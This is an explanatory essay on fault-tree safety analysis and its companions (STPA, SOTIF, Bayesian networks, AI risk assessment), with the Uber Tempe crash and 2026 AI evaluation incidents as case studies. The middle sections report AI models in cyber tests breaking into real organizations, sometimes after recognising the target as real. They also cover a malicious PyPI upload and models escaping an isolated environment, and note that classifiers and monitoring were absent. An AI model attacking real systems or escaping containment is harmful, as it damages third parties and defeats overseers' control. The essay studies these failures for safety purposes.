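The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak driver supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Under the theory of actual causality, by contrast, all six events in the cut set are causes in the same sense if the tree is right.

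This difference affects decisions about what to change. A company that focuses on the probable cause might replace the driver with a more careful one. But people are poor at watching automation that rarely fails, and this driver had already completed the route 73 times. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but seldom reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones.

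Uber changed most of the events in the tree before it resumed testing in December 2018. It removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to soften a collision. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Engineers had taken about nine months to solve the technical problems that had justified switching it off, by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and setting rules for which system controlled the brakes.

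Uber also ran a simulation of the crash with newer driving software, which detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But the engineers already knew how this pedestrian had died, so the simulation couldn't show how the software would handle a different unusual case.

### Anthropic's tests were not isolated

Companies that develop AI models test how well the models can break into computers. In one kind of test, a model must find a hidden piece of information in a made-up company's network. The test is harmless as long as the network is cut off from the internet. In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have obtained internet access, and found six in which a model broke into the systems of a real organization. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)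 describes the six runs, which involved three models and three organizations.

```
A model under test breaks into a real organization
└── AND
    ├── The model attacks a real system (W)
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── It treats the system as part of the test
    │       └── It identifies the system as real but continues
    ├── The test is connected to the internet (I)
    │       [assumed to be impossible]
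    ├── No classifier blocks the attack (K)
    │       [left out on purpose]
    ├── Nobody monitoring the run stops it (M)
    │       [no live monitoring]
    └── The organization's defences do not stop it (T)
            [failed when needed]
```

Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. This is reasonable if the test environment is isolated. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment, had misunderstood each other, and the machines could reach the internet. Neither company knew this, and nobody had checked every possible connection beforehand.

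The misunderstanding also affected the models' behaviour. Anthropic believed they had no internet access and told them so in its instructions, so a model that came across a real company's system had good reason to treat it as part of the test. The misunderstanding was therefore a common cause of I and W. It may also have made live monitoring seem unnecessary, since little can go wrong in a sealed environment.

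The false instructions only partly explain these failures. In four of the six runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but didn't stop. In another run, the model correctly reasoned that its action would be a real attack if the internet connection were real, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Only the newest model stopped after identifying its target as real, and by then it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against concluding from three uncontrolled cases that newer models behave better.

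In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", where misalignment means behaviour the developers did not intend. It is hard to choose between the two explanations because I and W are both causes in the tree. The models could not have reached the organizations if the connection had been closed, and they would not have attacked them if they had behaved better.

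Anthropic also states that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the attacks. If so, K belongs under the AND gate. But the company gives no test results for this claim, and the classifier in its programming assistant missed 17 percent of real dangerous actions.

The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, and Anthropic began its search on July 23, so the open connection was a latent fault for months. In a follow-up letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office objects that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins either.

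#### A safeguard that worked too late

In one of the six runs, the model published a harmful program to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download software. PyPI's automated security systems acted as a safeguard, detecting and removing the program even though nobody at Anthropic, Irregular or PyPI had been expecting it.

The program had been available for about an hour, and 15 real systems had run it, before PyPI's safeguard took effect. The safeguard may well have kept the program off thousands of other computers. It did not depend on Anthropic's beliefs about the test, so the misunderstanding that disabled the other safeguards could not affect it.

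### OpenAI's isolation failed

Anthropic began its search because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability.

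Anthropic's tests were supposed to be isolated but were not. OpenAI had a working barrier, but it failed when the models attacked it. A check for open connections would have revealed Anthropic's fault but probably not OpenAI's, because that weakness was unknown. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that OpenAI has since published an independent review of the incident by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

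A model that has been told to break into computers may search for a way out, as an attacker would, and a more capable model may find weaknesses that earlier models missed. So a barrier's record of containing older models in thousands of tests may not apply to the next model.

In a third incident, two safeguards were left out on purpose before the test began, rather than lost to a faulty barrier or a misunderstanding. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave one of Anthropic's models access to the internet, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model again ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The model then took a series of unauthorized actions on the internet.

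OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its incident, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

### Missing safeguards and failed ones

The table sorts the safeguards in these cases by whether they were missing from the start or failed when needed. It leaves out the models' own behaviour, which belongs under W.

| Case | Missing from the start | Failed when needed |
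|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Volvo's braking, second person, hard braking by Uber's system | Driver |
| Anthropic's tests | Isolation, classifiers, live monitoring | The organizations' defences |
| AISI's test | Isolation, cyber safeguards | None mentioned |
| OpenAI's test | None mentioned | Isolation, Hugging Face's defences |

That makes eight missing safeguards and four that failed. The count depends on how finely one divides them and on which safeguards the published accounts mention. Uber's braking could also count as failed rather than missing, since it existed and might have worked if the system had recognized the danger sooner.

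People had knowingly removed or left out most of the eight missing safeguards, usually for a sensible reason. Uber switched off Volvo's braking to avoid conflicts between two braking systems, and Anthropic left out its classifiers to measure its models' full abilities. These decisions were safer and easier to justify with other safeguards in place, such as two people watching the road in Uber's case and an isolated environment in Anthropic's. Problems arose when those other safeguards were missing too.

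An analyst can look for this before an accident by setting every event that is already true to 1 and reading the remaining cut sets. This requires no failure probabilities, but someone has to check the actual equipment rather than the plans. At Anthropic, a check against the plans would have shown the isolation as present.

### Why these cases can't give failure rates

It would be a mistake to conclude that two safeguards in three are missing in ordinary use. Accidents are more likely when a safeguard is missing, so missing safeguards are overrepresented among them. Suppose that a safeguard is missing on 1 percent of the occasions when it is needed, and that otherwise it fails once in 1,000 times. Out of a million such occasions,

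- it is missing on 10,000, and all of these end in harm
- it is present on 990,000, and 990 of these end in harm

The safeguard was missing in 10,000 of the 10,990 accidents, or 91 percent, even though it was in place 99 percent of the time.

Accident reports can't show how often a safeguard fails when needed, because they leave out the occasions when it worked. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The system or a driver presumably avoided hitting those people, but accident reports don't cover those encounters.

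Anthropic's search covered ordinary runs as well as the ones that went wrong, so it might seem to provide a rate:

6 / 141,006 ≈ 1 in 23,500

But this is the share of all the runs searched that ended in a break-in. It is not the isolation's probability of failure on demand, which would require counting the runs in which a model tried to reach the internet and those in which it succeeded. The share also doesn't give a rate for other companies, because their test environments and models differ.

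It is also hard to tell from these cases how common such incidents are. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, so the two announcements are not independent evidence. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on AI, cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. The true number of incidents could be higher than the number published, because companies that have not searched their records might have had incidents without knowing it.

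Anthropic has since added a test that could help measure one of the missing rates. It gives the model a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution and checks what the model does. Enough runs would show how often a model attacks something it shouldn't, at least in situations that resemble the test.

### What looks obvious afterwards

The tree for Tempe contains only the events that led to this death. Before the crash, an analyst would have had to draw many other branches and decide which ones mattered. Apart from the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. In 33 of these, another vehicle had hit Uber's car, usually from behind. An analyst with a limited budget who relied on these records might well have worried more about rear-end collisions than about hitting a person with a bicycle.

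When Anthropic ran its tests, the internet connection was one of many settings that could have been wrong. The need to check it seems obvious to anyone who knows how the tests ended. An investigator should therefore ask what people knew when they made each decision, and draw the branches that did not lead to an accident as well as the one that did.

Uber's training course had drivers practise with motorized dummies that crossed outside crosswalks, so the company knew about this danger even though its software did not account for it. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated such pedestrians when testing in a city, and should have had other safeguards ready for when its system failed to recognize them.

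## What a fault tree leaves out

Critics of fault trees raise four problems. The first is that an accident can happen when no part is broken. The sensors on the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe were all working, so an engineer who looked only for broken parts would have found little wrong. The second is that events in a tree either happen or don't, which leaves out partial failures and the order of events. The other two are that people change their behaviour when they know a safeguard is there, and that nobody can list every cause.

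### Order and degree

An AND gate does not represent the order in which its inputs occur, although that order can determine whether anyone is in danger. Suppose a driverless train has a main camera, a spare, and a switch that turns on the spare when the main camera fails. If the switch breaks before the main camera fails, the spare never turns on and the train has no view of the track. If the main camera fails first, the spare is already running when the switch breaks, so the broken switch does no harm.

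*Dynamic fault trees* have extra gates for such cases. The output of a *priority-AND gate* occurs only if all its inputs occur in a stated order, here "the switch breaks" and then "the main camera dies". Let the camera die with probability 0.1 in a year and the switch break with probability 0.02, independently and without repairs. An ordinary AND gate gives

0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002

for both. If each part is equally likely to fail at any time of year, only about half of these cases have the dangerous order, so the priority-AND gate gives about 0.001. An analyst who ignores the order will always err on the safe side in this way, because the cases in one particular order are a subset of all the cases. It is more dangerous to overlook that one failure can speed up another. If one of two pumps stops and the other then has to do all the work, the second will wear out faster than an ordinary tree would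 suggest.

Engineers often calculate such probabilities with a *Markov chain*, a list of the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. The camera and switch have five states: both work, only the camera has failed, only the switch has failed, both have failed with the camera first, and both have failed with the switch first. Ten parts have almost ten million states if every order of failure is counted separately. Engineers therefore have reason to use these methods only for the parts of a system where order matters. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) combines fault trees with Markov chains for software-controlled systems. But people may not find such combinations easy to apply. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) summarizes two earlier experiments in which participants preferred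 dynamic fault trees to another notation for states and events, and preferred that notation to fault trees with Markov chains.

An analyst can often avoid any of this by wording the event carefully. For example, "the switch is already broken when the camera fails" specifies the order of the two failures. A model that monitors a doorway may process many pictures before the door closes, and missing a person in one of them may not matter. The basic event should therefore be "the model fails to detect the person in time to stop the door".

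Careful wording also helps with safeguards that only partly work. Suppose an old pressure sensor reacts slowly, so the door pinches a hand before it reopens. The sensor counts as failed in the tree for "the door bruises a passenger" but not in the tree for "the door breaks a bone". The analyst needs a separate tree for each degree of injury.

*Fuzzy fault trees* sound like a solution to this problem but solve a different one. In the version by Dang and colleagues, a safeguard still either works or fails, and the fuzzy part is its probability of failure. They return to the road trip and give the phone two possible failure probabilities, 0.5 with a trust of 0.7 and 0.8 with a trust of 1. (These degrees of trust are not probabilities and need not add up to one.) The car still fails with probability 0.46, so the trip fails with probability

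0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23, with a trust of 0.7, or 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368, with a trust of 1

The method also works for ranges. In an ordinary fault tree, an extra failure can never make the top event less likely, so an analyst can calculate the tree once with the lowest value of every probability and once with the highest, and repeat this for each level of trust. For example, the camera-only door traps a passenger once in ten million closings. Adding a sensor that fails between once in 100 and once in 10,000 demands reduces this to between one trapping in a billion closings and one in 100 billion. A range shows uncertainty that a single figure leaves out, but somebody still has to supply the range, and an overconfident expert will supply one that is too narrow.

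### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262, a safety standard for carmakers, covers systems that deviate from their specified behaviour, for example because a computer crashes. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (published in 2022), covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, which concerns systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains how the standard describes such dangers. A *functional insufficiency* in a system's specification or performance leads to hazardous behaviour when a *triggering condition* activates it. Uber's software had an insufficiency of specification because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the triggering condition was a woman doing so. An obstacle detector that is supposed to recognize wheelchair users but cannot has an insufficiency of performance.

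A fault tree can include such dangers if the analyst looks for them. The wrong prediction, W, is already a basic event, and it can occur when nothing is broken. But an analyst who only asks how each part could break will miss these dangers, much as AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 left out programming errors.

Marc Zeller of Siemens has designed a fault tree with separate elements for these weaknesses. It extends the *component fault tree*, in which every component has a small tree with inputs and outputs, and the analyst connects these trees as the components are connected in the machine. If a machine has two identical computers, the analyst draws the computer's tree once and uses it twice. *Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)* (Zeller, 2022) adds "deficiencies", each of which combines an insufficiency with the conditions that trigger it. The trees also include the measures meant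 to counter each failure or deficiency.

In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller applied the method to the PANORover, a small vehicle that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. Ultrasonic sensors measure the distance to obstacles, a neural network detects pedestrians in camera images, and another component combines the results. Zeller considered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. He drew a tree for each component, from the actuators back to the sensors, and used the minimal cut sets to find where a countermeasure was missing.

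The following tree is much simpler than Zeller's, and its two deficiencies are invented:

```
The rover hits a pedestrian
└── AND
    ├── A pedestrian is in its path (P)
    └── The rover does not stop
        └── OR
            ├── The brakes fail (B)
            └── AND
                ├── The camera side reports nobody
                │   └── OR
                │       ├── The camera is broken (C)
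                │       └── DEFICIENCY: the network misses
                │           a person in a dark coat (D1)
                └── The ultrasonic side reports nothing
                    └── OR
                        ├── The ultrasonic sensor is broken (U)
                        └── DEFICIENCY: a thick coat
                            absorbs the sound (D2)
```

As a formula, this is

H = P · (B + (C + D1) · (U + D2))

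One of the five minimal cut sets in the rover's fault tree is {P, D1, D2}, in which every part of the rover works. A tree that included only broken parts would miss this combination.

A single coat can also trigger both deficiencies, although they look like two separate failures. Both weaknesses are permanent, so each deficiency occurs whenever its trigger does. If the pedestrian wears a winter coat that is both dark and thick (K), then D1 · D2 = K · K = K, and the cut set shrinks to {P, K}, so a pedestrian in such a coat is enough to cause the top event. An analyst who combines each weakness with its trigger can easily overlook this common cause. Zeller recognizes that drawing the weakness and trigger separately is sometimes better, and lists the question as open.

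Zeller reported that the rover study showed the method was feasible, and that it helped engineers and safety experts communicate. He did not compare it with an ordinary fault tree, and he had no way yet to assign probabilities to deficiencies. Safe.trAIn, a project on driverless regional trains that was due to end in December 2024, planned to use the same trees for its obstacle detection.

A fault tree also depends on who draws it. In *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations* (2021), Reiter, Zeller and colleagues point out that analysts make subjective assumptions about how a failure spreads from one component to the next. The paper proposes checking these assumptions by simulating the effects of errors.

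Suppliers also may not know which vehicle their component will end up in. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes how ISO 21448 lets them assume how a vehicle will use the component, derive the insufficiencies that matter and how often each is allowed to occur, and document all of this for the carmaker. These target rates can go into a fault tree provisionally, but someone still has to show by testing that the component meets them.

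### When people rely on a safeguard

Say that a driver supervising an automated car overlooks one dangerous error in ten. The company adds emergency braking, which fails on one demand in five. If the driver stays as careful as before, the chance that both fail is

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

But if she trusts the brakes and starts looking at her phone, she may overlook six errors in ten, and the chance becomes

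0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The car is now more dangerous than it was without the brakes. The figures are invented, and a driver's inattention would be less likely to cancel out the benefit of a more reliable safeguard. If the brakes failed only once in 100 demands, the car would be safer with them than without them, even if the driver never watched the road.

Companies also respond to safeguards. A railway whose new door is ten times safer may get permission to use it on twenty times as many trains. Each passenger is then safer, but the doors trap twice as many people in total.

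*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a May 2016 accident in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing a highway, and the driver died. The NTSB found that the system could not identify a truck crossing its path, and that the design allowed the driver to rely too much on the automation and disengage from driving for long periods.

An analyst can account for this by re-estimating the driver's miss rate whenever the car gets a new safeguard, but nothing in the fault tree indicates that a new estimate is needed. A fault tree also has no loops, so it cannot show that a driver who sees the car perform well pays less attention and then has fewer chances to notice when it performs badly.

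#### Analysing control and feedback

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, proposed a different model of accidents in the early 2000s. It treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organizations, and attributes accidents to inadequate control. She argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The override on the train door shows that it is not sufficient, because every part can work perfectly while the door traps somebody.

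Leveson and John Thomas turned the model into a method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe its four steps:

1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, which hazards could lead to them, and which parts of the system they can influence.
2. They draw the system as a set of control loops. A controller, which can be a program, a person or an organization, acts on something and receives feedback about it. The controller also has a *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls.
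3. They look for control actions that would be unsafe in some situation.
4. They work out why a controller might take such an action, for instance because feedback is missing or the process model is wrong, and write safety requirements to prevent it.

For the third step, Dobbe lists four types of control error. The table applies them to the computer that controls the train door.

| Type of error | Example |
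|---|---|
| An unsafe action | The computer closes the door on a passenger |
| A missing action | It does not reopen the door on a trapped hand |
| Wrong timing | It reopens the door after the train has started to move |
| Wrong duration | It reopens the door but closes it again before the hand is free |

The fault tree for the door contains similar failures, but STPA adds more when the analysts consider the operator. In the fault tree, "an operator has overridden the safety systems" is a basic event, so the analysis stops there. STPA treats the operator as another controller, and the analysts ask why a sensible person would press the override. Perhaps the screen shows only "door fault", without a picture, so the operator thinks the doorway is empty. The operator may also be more tempted to press it if a manager penalizes late departures. The railway could then give the operator a view of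 the doorway and change how it treats delays.

Dobbe also applies this thinking to a case without machinery, in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The country's data protection agency concluded that a risk classification system had played a part. Some families lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the model of the process should have included what a false accusation does to a family's finances and health. The designers could then have derived requirements from it, such as a proper way to contest the decision. A fault tree for "a family loses its home after a false accusation" could lead to the same requirement, but only if someone thought of that top event. STPA analysts begin by asking what the people affected could lose.

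Rismani and colleagues tested STPA on three AI systems: a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and programs that generate pictures for storyboards. They found that its steps work for AI but need adapting, since a simple statistical model and an opaque image generator raise different problems. Their guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), covers development as well as use. They conclude that PHASE helps analysts detect hazards that build up from several small problems and trace each harm to somebody who can reduce it. But they did the analyses themselves and did not draw fault trees of the same systems, so the study can't show how much a fault tree would have missed.

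Critics also call fault trees reductive because analysts break an accident down into a chain of component failures and human errors. This criticism is fair for many trees in practice but less fair for the method itself, since a cut set is a combination of events rather than a chain, and its events need not be failures.

#### What each method finds

Few studies directly compare fault trees with STPA. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* describes a case study in which STPA found hazards that ARP 4761, the aerospace industry's standard process, had omitted. Most of these involved software, human factors or operations. ARP 4761 combines several methods, which can include fault trees, so the case study does not show what a fault tree alone would have found. The paper's review of earlier research found no experiments comparing fault trees with STPA.

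STPA can miss hazards too. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared it with DeepSTPA, an extension that also covers how developers build a learned model and how its parts work in use. Ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, though DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. The paper introduced DeepSTPA, so the comparison was not independent.

STPA also doesn't produce probabilities. A team can finish with a list of fifty ways for an operator to press the override wrongly and not know which to deal with first. The two methods work well together because STPA finds events, and a fault tree shows which combinations of them cause harm and how likely those combinations are. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, cites a project that combined STPA with fault trees for robots that work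 with people. A German paper, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), uses STPA to find the triggering conditions that ISO 21448 addresses.

### Causes that nobody listed

Analysts will miss some causes, however carefully they search. Adding a missing cause to a fault tree can only raise the probability of the top event, so the calculated probability is a lower bound if the other numbers are right.

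A fault tree for a train door may leave out only a few causes, but the problem is much worse for general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and use other software. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network in this way. A capable model may also find a route to harm that nobody included in the tree, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped through an unknown vulnerability.

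A general-purpose model can also cause harm by working well. A model that writes excellent code for a criminal has not failed in any ordinary sense, so an analyst looking for failures would overlook this harm. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors consider harms from competence as well as incompetence.

Their framework adapts *probabilistic risk assessment*, the nuclear industry's combination of fault trees, event trees and estimates of likelihood. Assessors work through a long list of the model's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, along with the parts of society it could affect. For each, they imagine how harm could come about, reasoning both forwards from the model and backwards from the harm. They then split the scenario into steps, for example

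P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Multiplying invented values of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.001 gives nine in a million. The assessors would record a wide range instead, because they don't know enough to justify a precise figure. They also write down their evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them.

The framework's summary shows the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of their combined risk. This keeps a serious danger from disappearing in an average, but it can hide the total. If ten independent scenarios each have a probability of one in 1,000, the rule for OR gates gives a probability of about one in 100 that at least one will occur. A reader would have to notice the combined risk from the full table of scenarios, which the framework also provides.

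Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on expert judgment, that different teams may not reproduce them, and that nobody can check predictions about events that have never happened. The list of capabilities makes assessors less likely to overlook a danger, but it cannot guarantee that they think of everything. In 2025 the tool was a spreadsheet in early testing.

#### Bayesian networks

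*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such methods. One option is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect each event to the events that affect it. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of those other events occurring or not. An AND gate is a special case, in which the table gives a probability of 1 if all the inputs have occurred and 0 otherwise.

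Because the tables can contain any probability, a Bayesian network can represent conditions that make a failure more likely without making it certain. It can also have a sensor that is working, slow or dead. And it lets the analyst update the other probabilities after observing an event. Say that one doorway in ten is dark, and that a camera model misses one person in 100 in the dark and one in 10,000 in good light. The overall miss rate is

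0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00109

If the model has just missed somebody, the chance that the doorway was dark is

0.1 × 0.01 / 0.00109 ≈ 0.92

The analyst can then use this figure to work out how likely a second model is to miss the same person. Zeller suggests using Bayesian networks to quantify deficiencies, perhaps because a trigger like darkness is easy to include in one.

Jackson and colleagues also list the drawbacks of Bayesian networks. The tables grow exponentially with the number of influences, so an event with ten influences, each with two possible states, needs 1,024 rows. Experts find it hard to supply good numbers for these tables, especially where there is little historical data. A standard Bayesian network also has no loops, so it needs an extension to show a driver gradually relaxing, such as a separate copy of each event for every point in time.

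Leaving out the connections between uncertain quantities is easier but seldom justified. A model with n uncertain quantities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, so five quantities form 10 pairs and ten quantities form 45. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk assume no relation.

The workshop did not settle which kind of diagram suits which risk. Jackson and colleagues found some support for building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models may give different estimates of a risk but show that the same one of three safeguards reduces it most, which may be enough to make a decision. The participants noted that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, which can help in choosing between safeguards but not in showing that a system is safe enough. Wisakanto is a co-author of the workshop paper, so the paper's praise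 for the 2025 framework is not independent.

#### Safeguards against unknown causes

An analyst can't list unknown causes but can still protect against some of them. Let Q stand for every cause of a dangerous door closing that nobody has thought of. If the pressure sensor works whatever made the door close, then

H = P · (W + Q) · S

and the sensor reduces the unknown risk along with the known one. The hardware circuit on the Therac-25 was valuable for this reason. The argument fails for causes that bypass the safeguard or also disable it.

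Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend something similar on a larger scale. They found that all five fields they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks. They want the same for advanced AI but acknowledge that today's models are too opaque to provide strong guarantees. A general-purpose model also has no single place, like the edge of a door, where a designer could put a sensor. The next harm may be one that nobody has named, in which case there is no top event to build a tree from and no safeguard against that harm.

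### Where a fault tree is enough

A fault tree is adequate when the harm is clearly defined, few routes lead to it, engineers can test the safeguard, and the people involved have little opportunity to change their behaviour in response. Systems with machine guards, simple door sensors or radiation cut-offs are good examples. A learned model can be part of such a system if the safeguard does not depend on why the model was wrong.

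Other systems need a second method alongside the fault tree, and the car industry already treats this as normal. VDA (2025), a German industry handbook, describes fault trees, ISO 21448 analysis and STPA as separate methods and gives an overview of how to choose among them.

| System | Example | Useful companion |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that take over from each other | A spare camera | Dynamic fault tree or Markov chain |
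| A model that interprets an open environment | A car in city traffic | ISO 21448 analysis |
| People who supervise or override the model | A hospital's scan review | STPA |
| Conditions that affect many components by degrees | Two cameras in changing light | Bayesian network |
| A general-purpose model | An assistant that can run commands | Probabilistic risk assessment for AI |

A fault tree can be useful even for a general-purpose assistant if it covers one harm at a time. For example, "the assistant deletes files the user wanted to keep" is specific enough that an analyst can draw the classifier, the user's approval and the backup as safeguards, and check whether one mistake defeats all of them. The developer needs a separate tree for leaked passwords, and a broader search for harms that do not have a tree yet.
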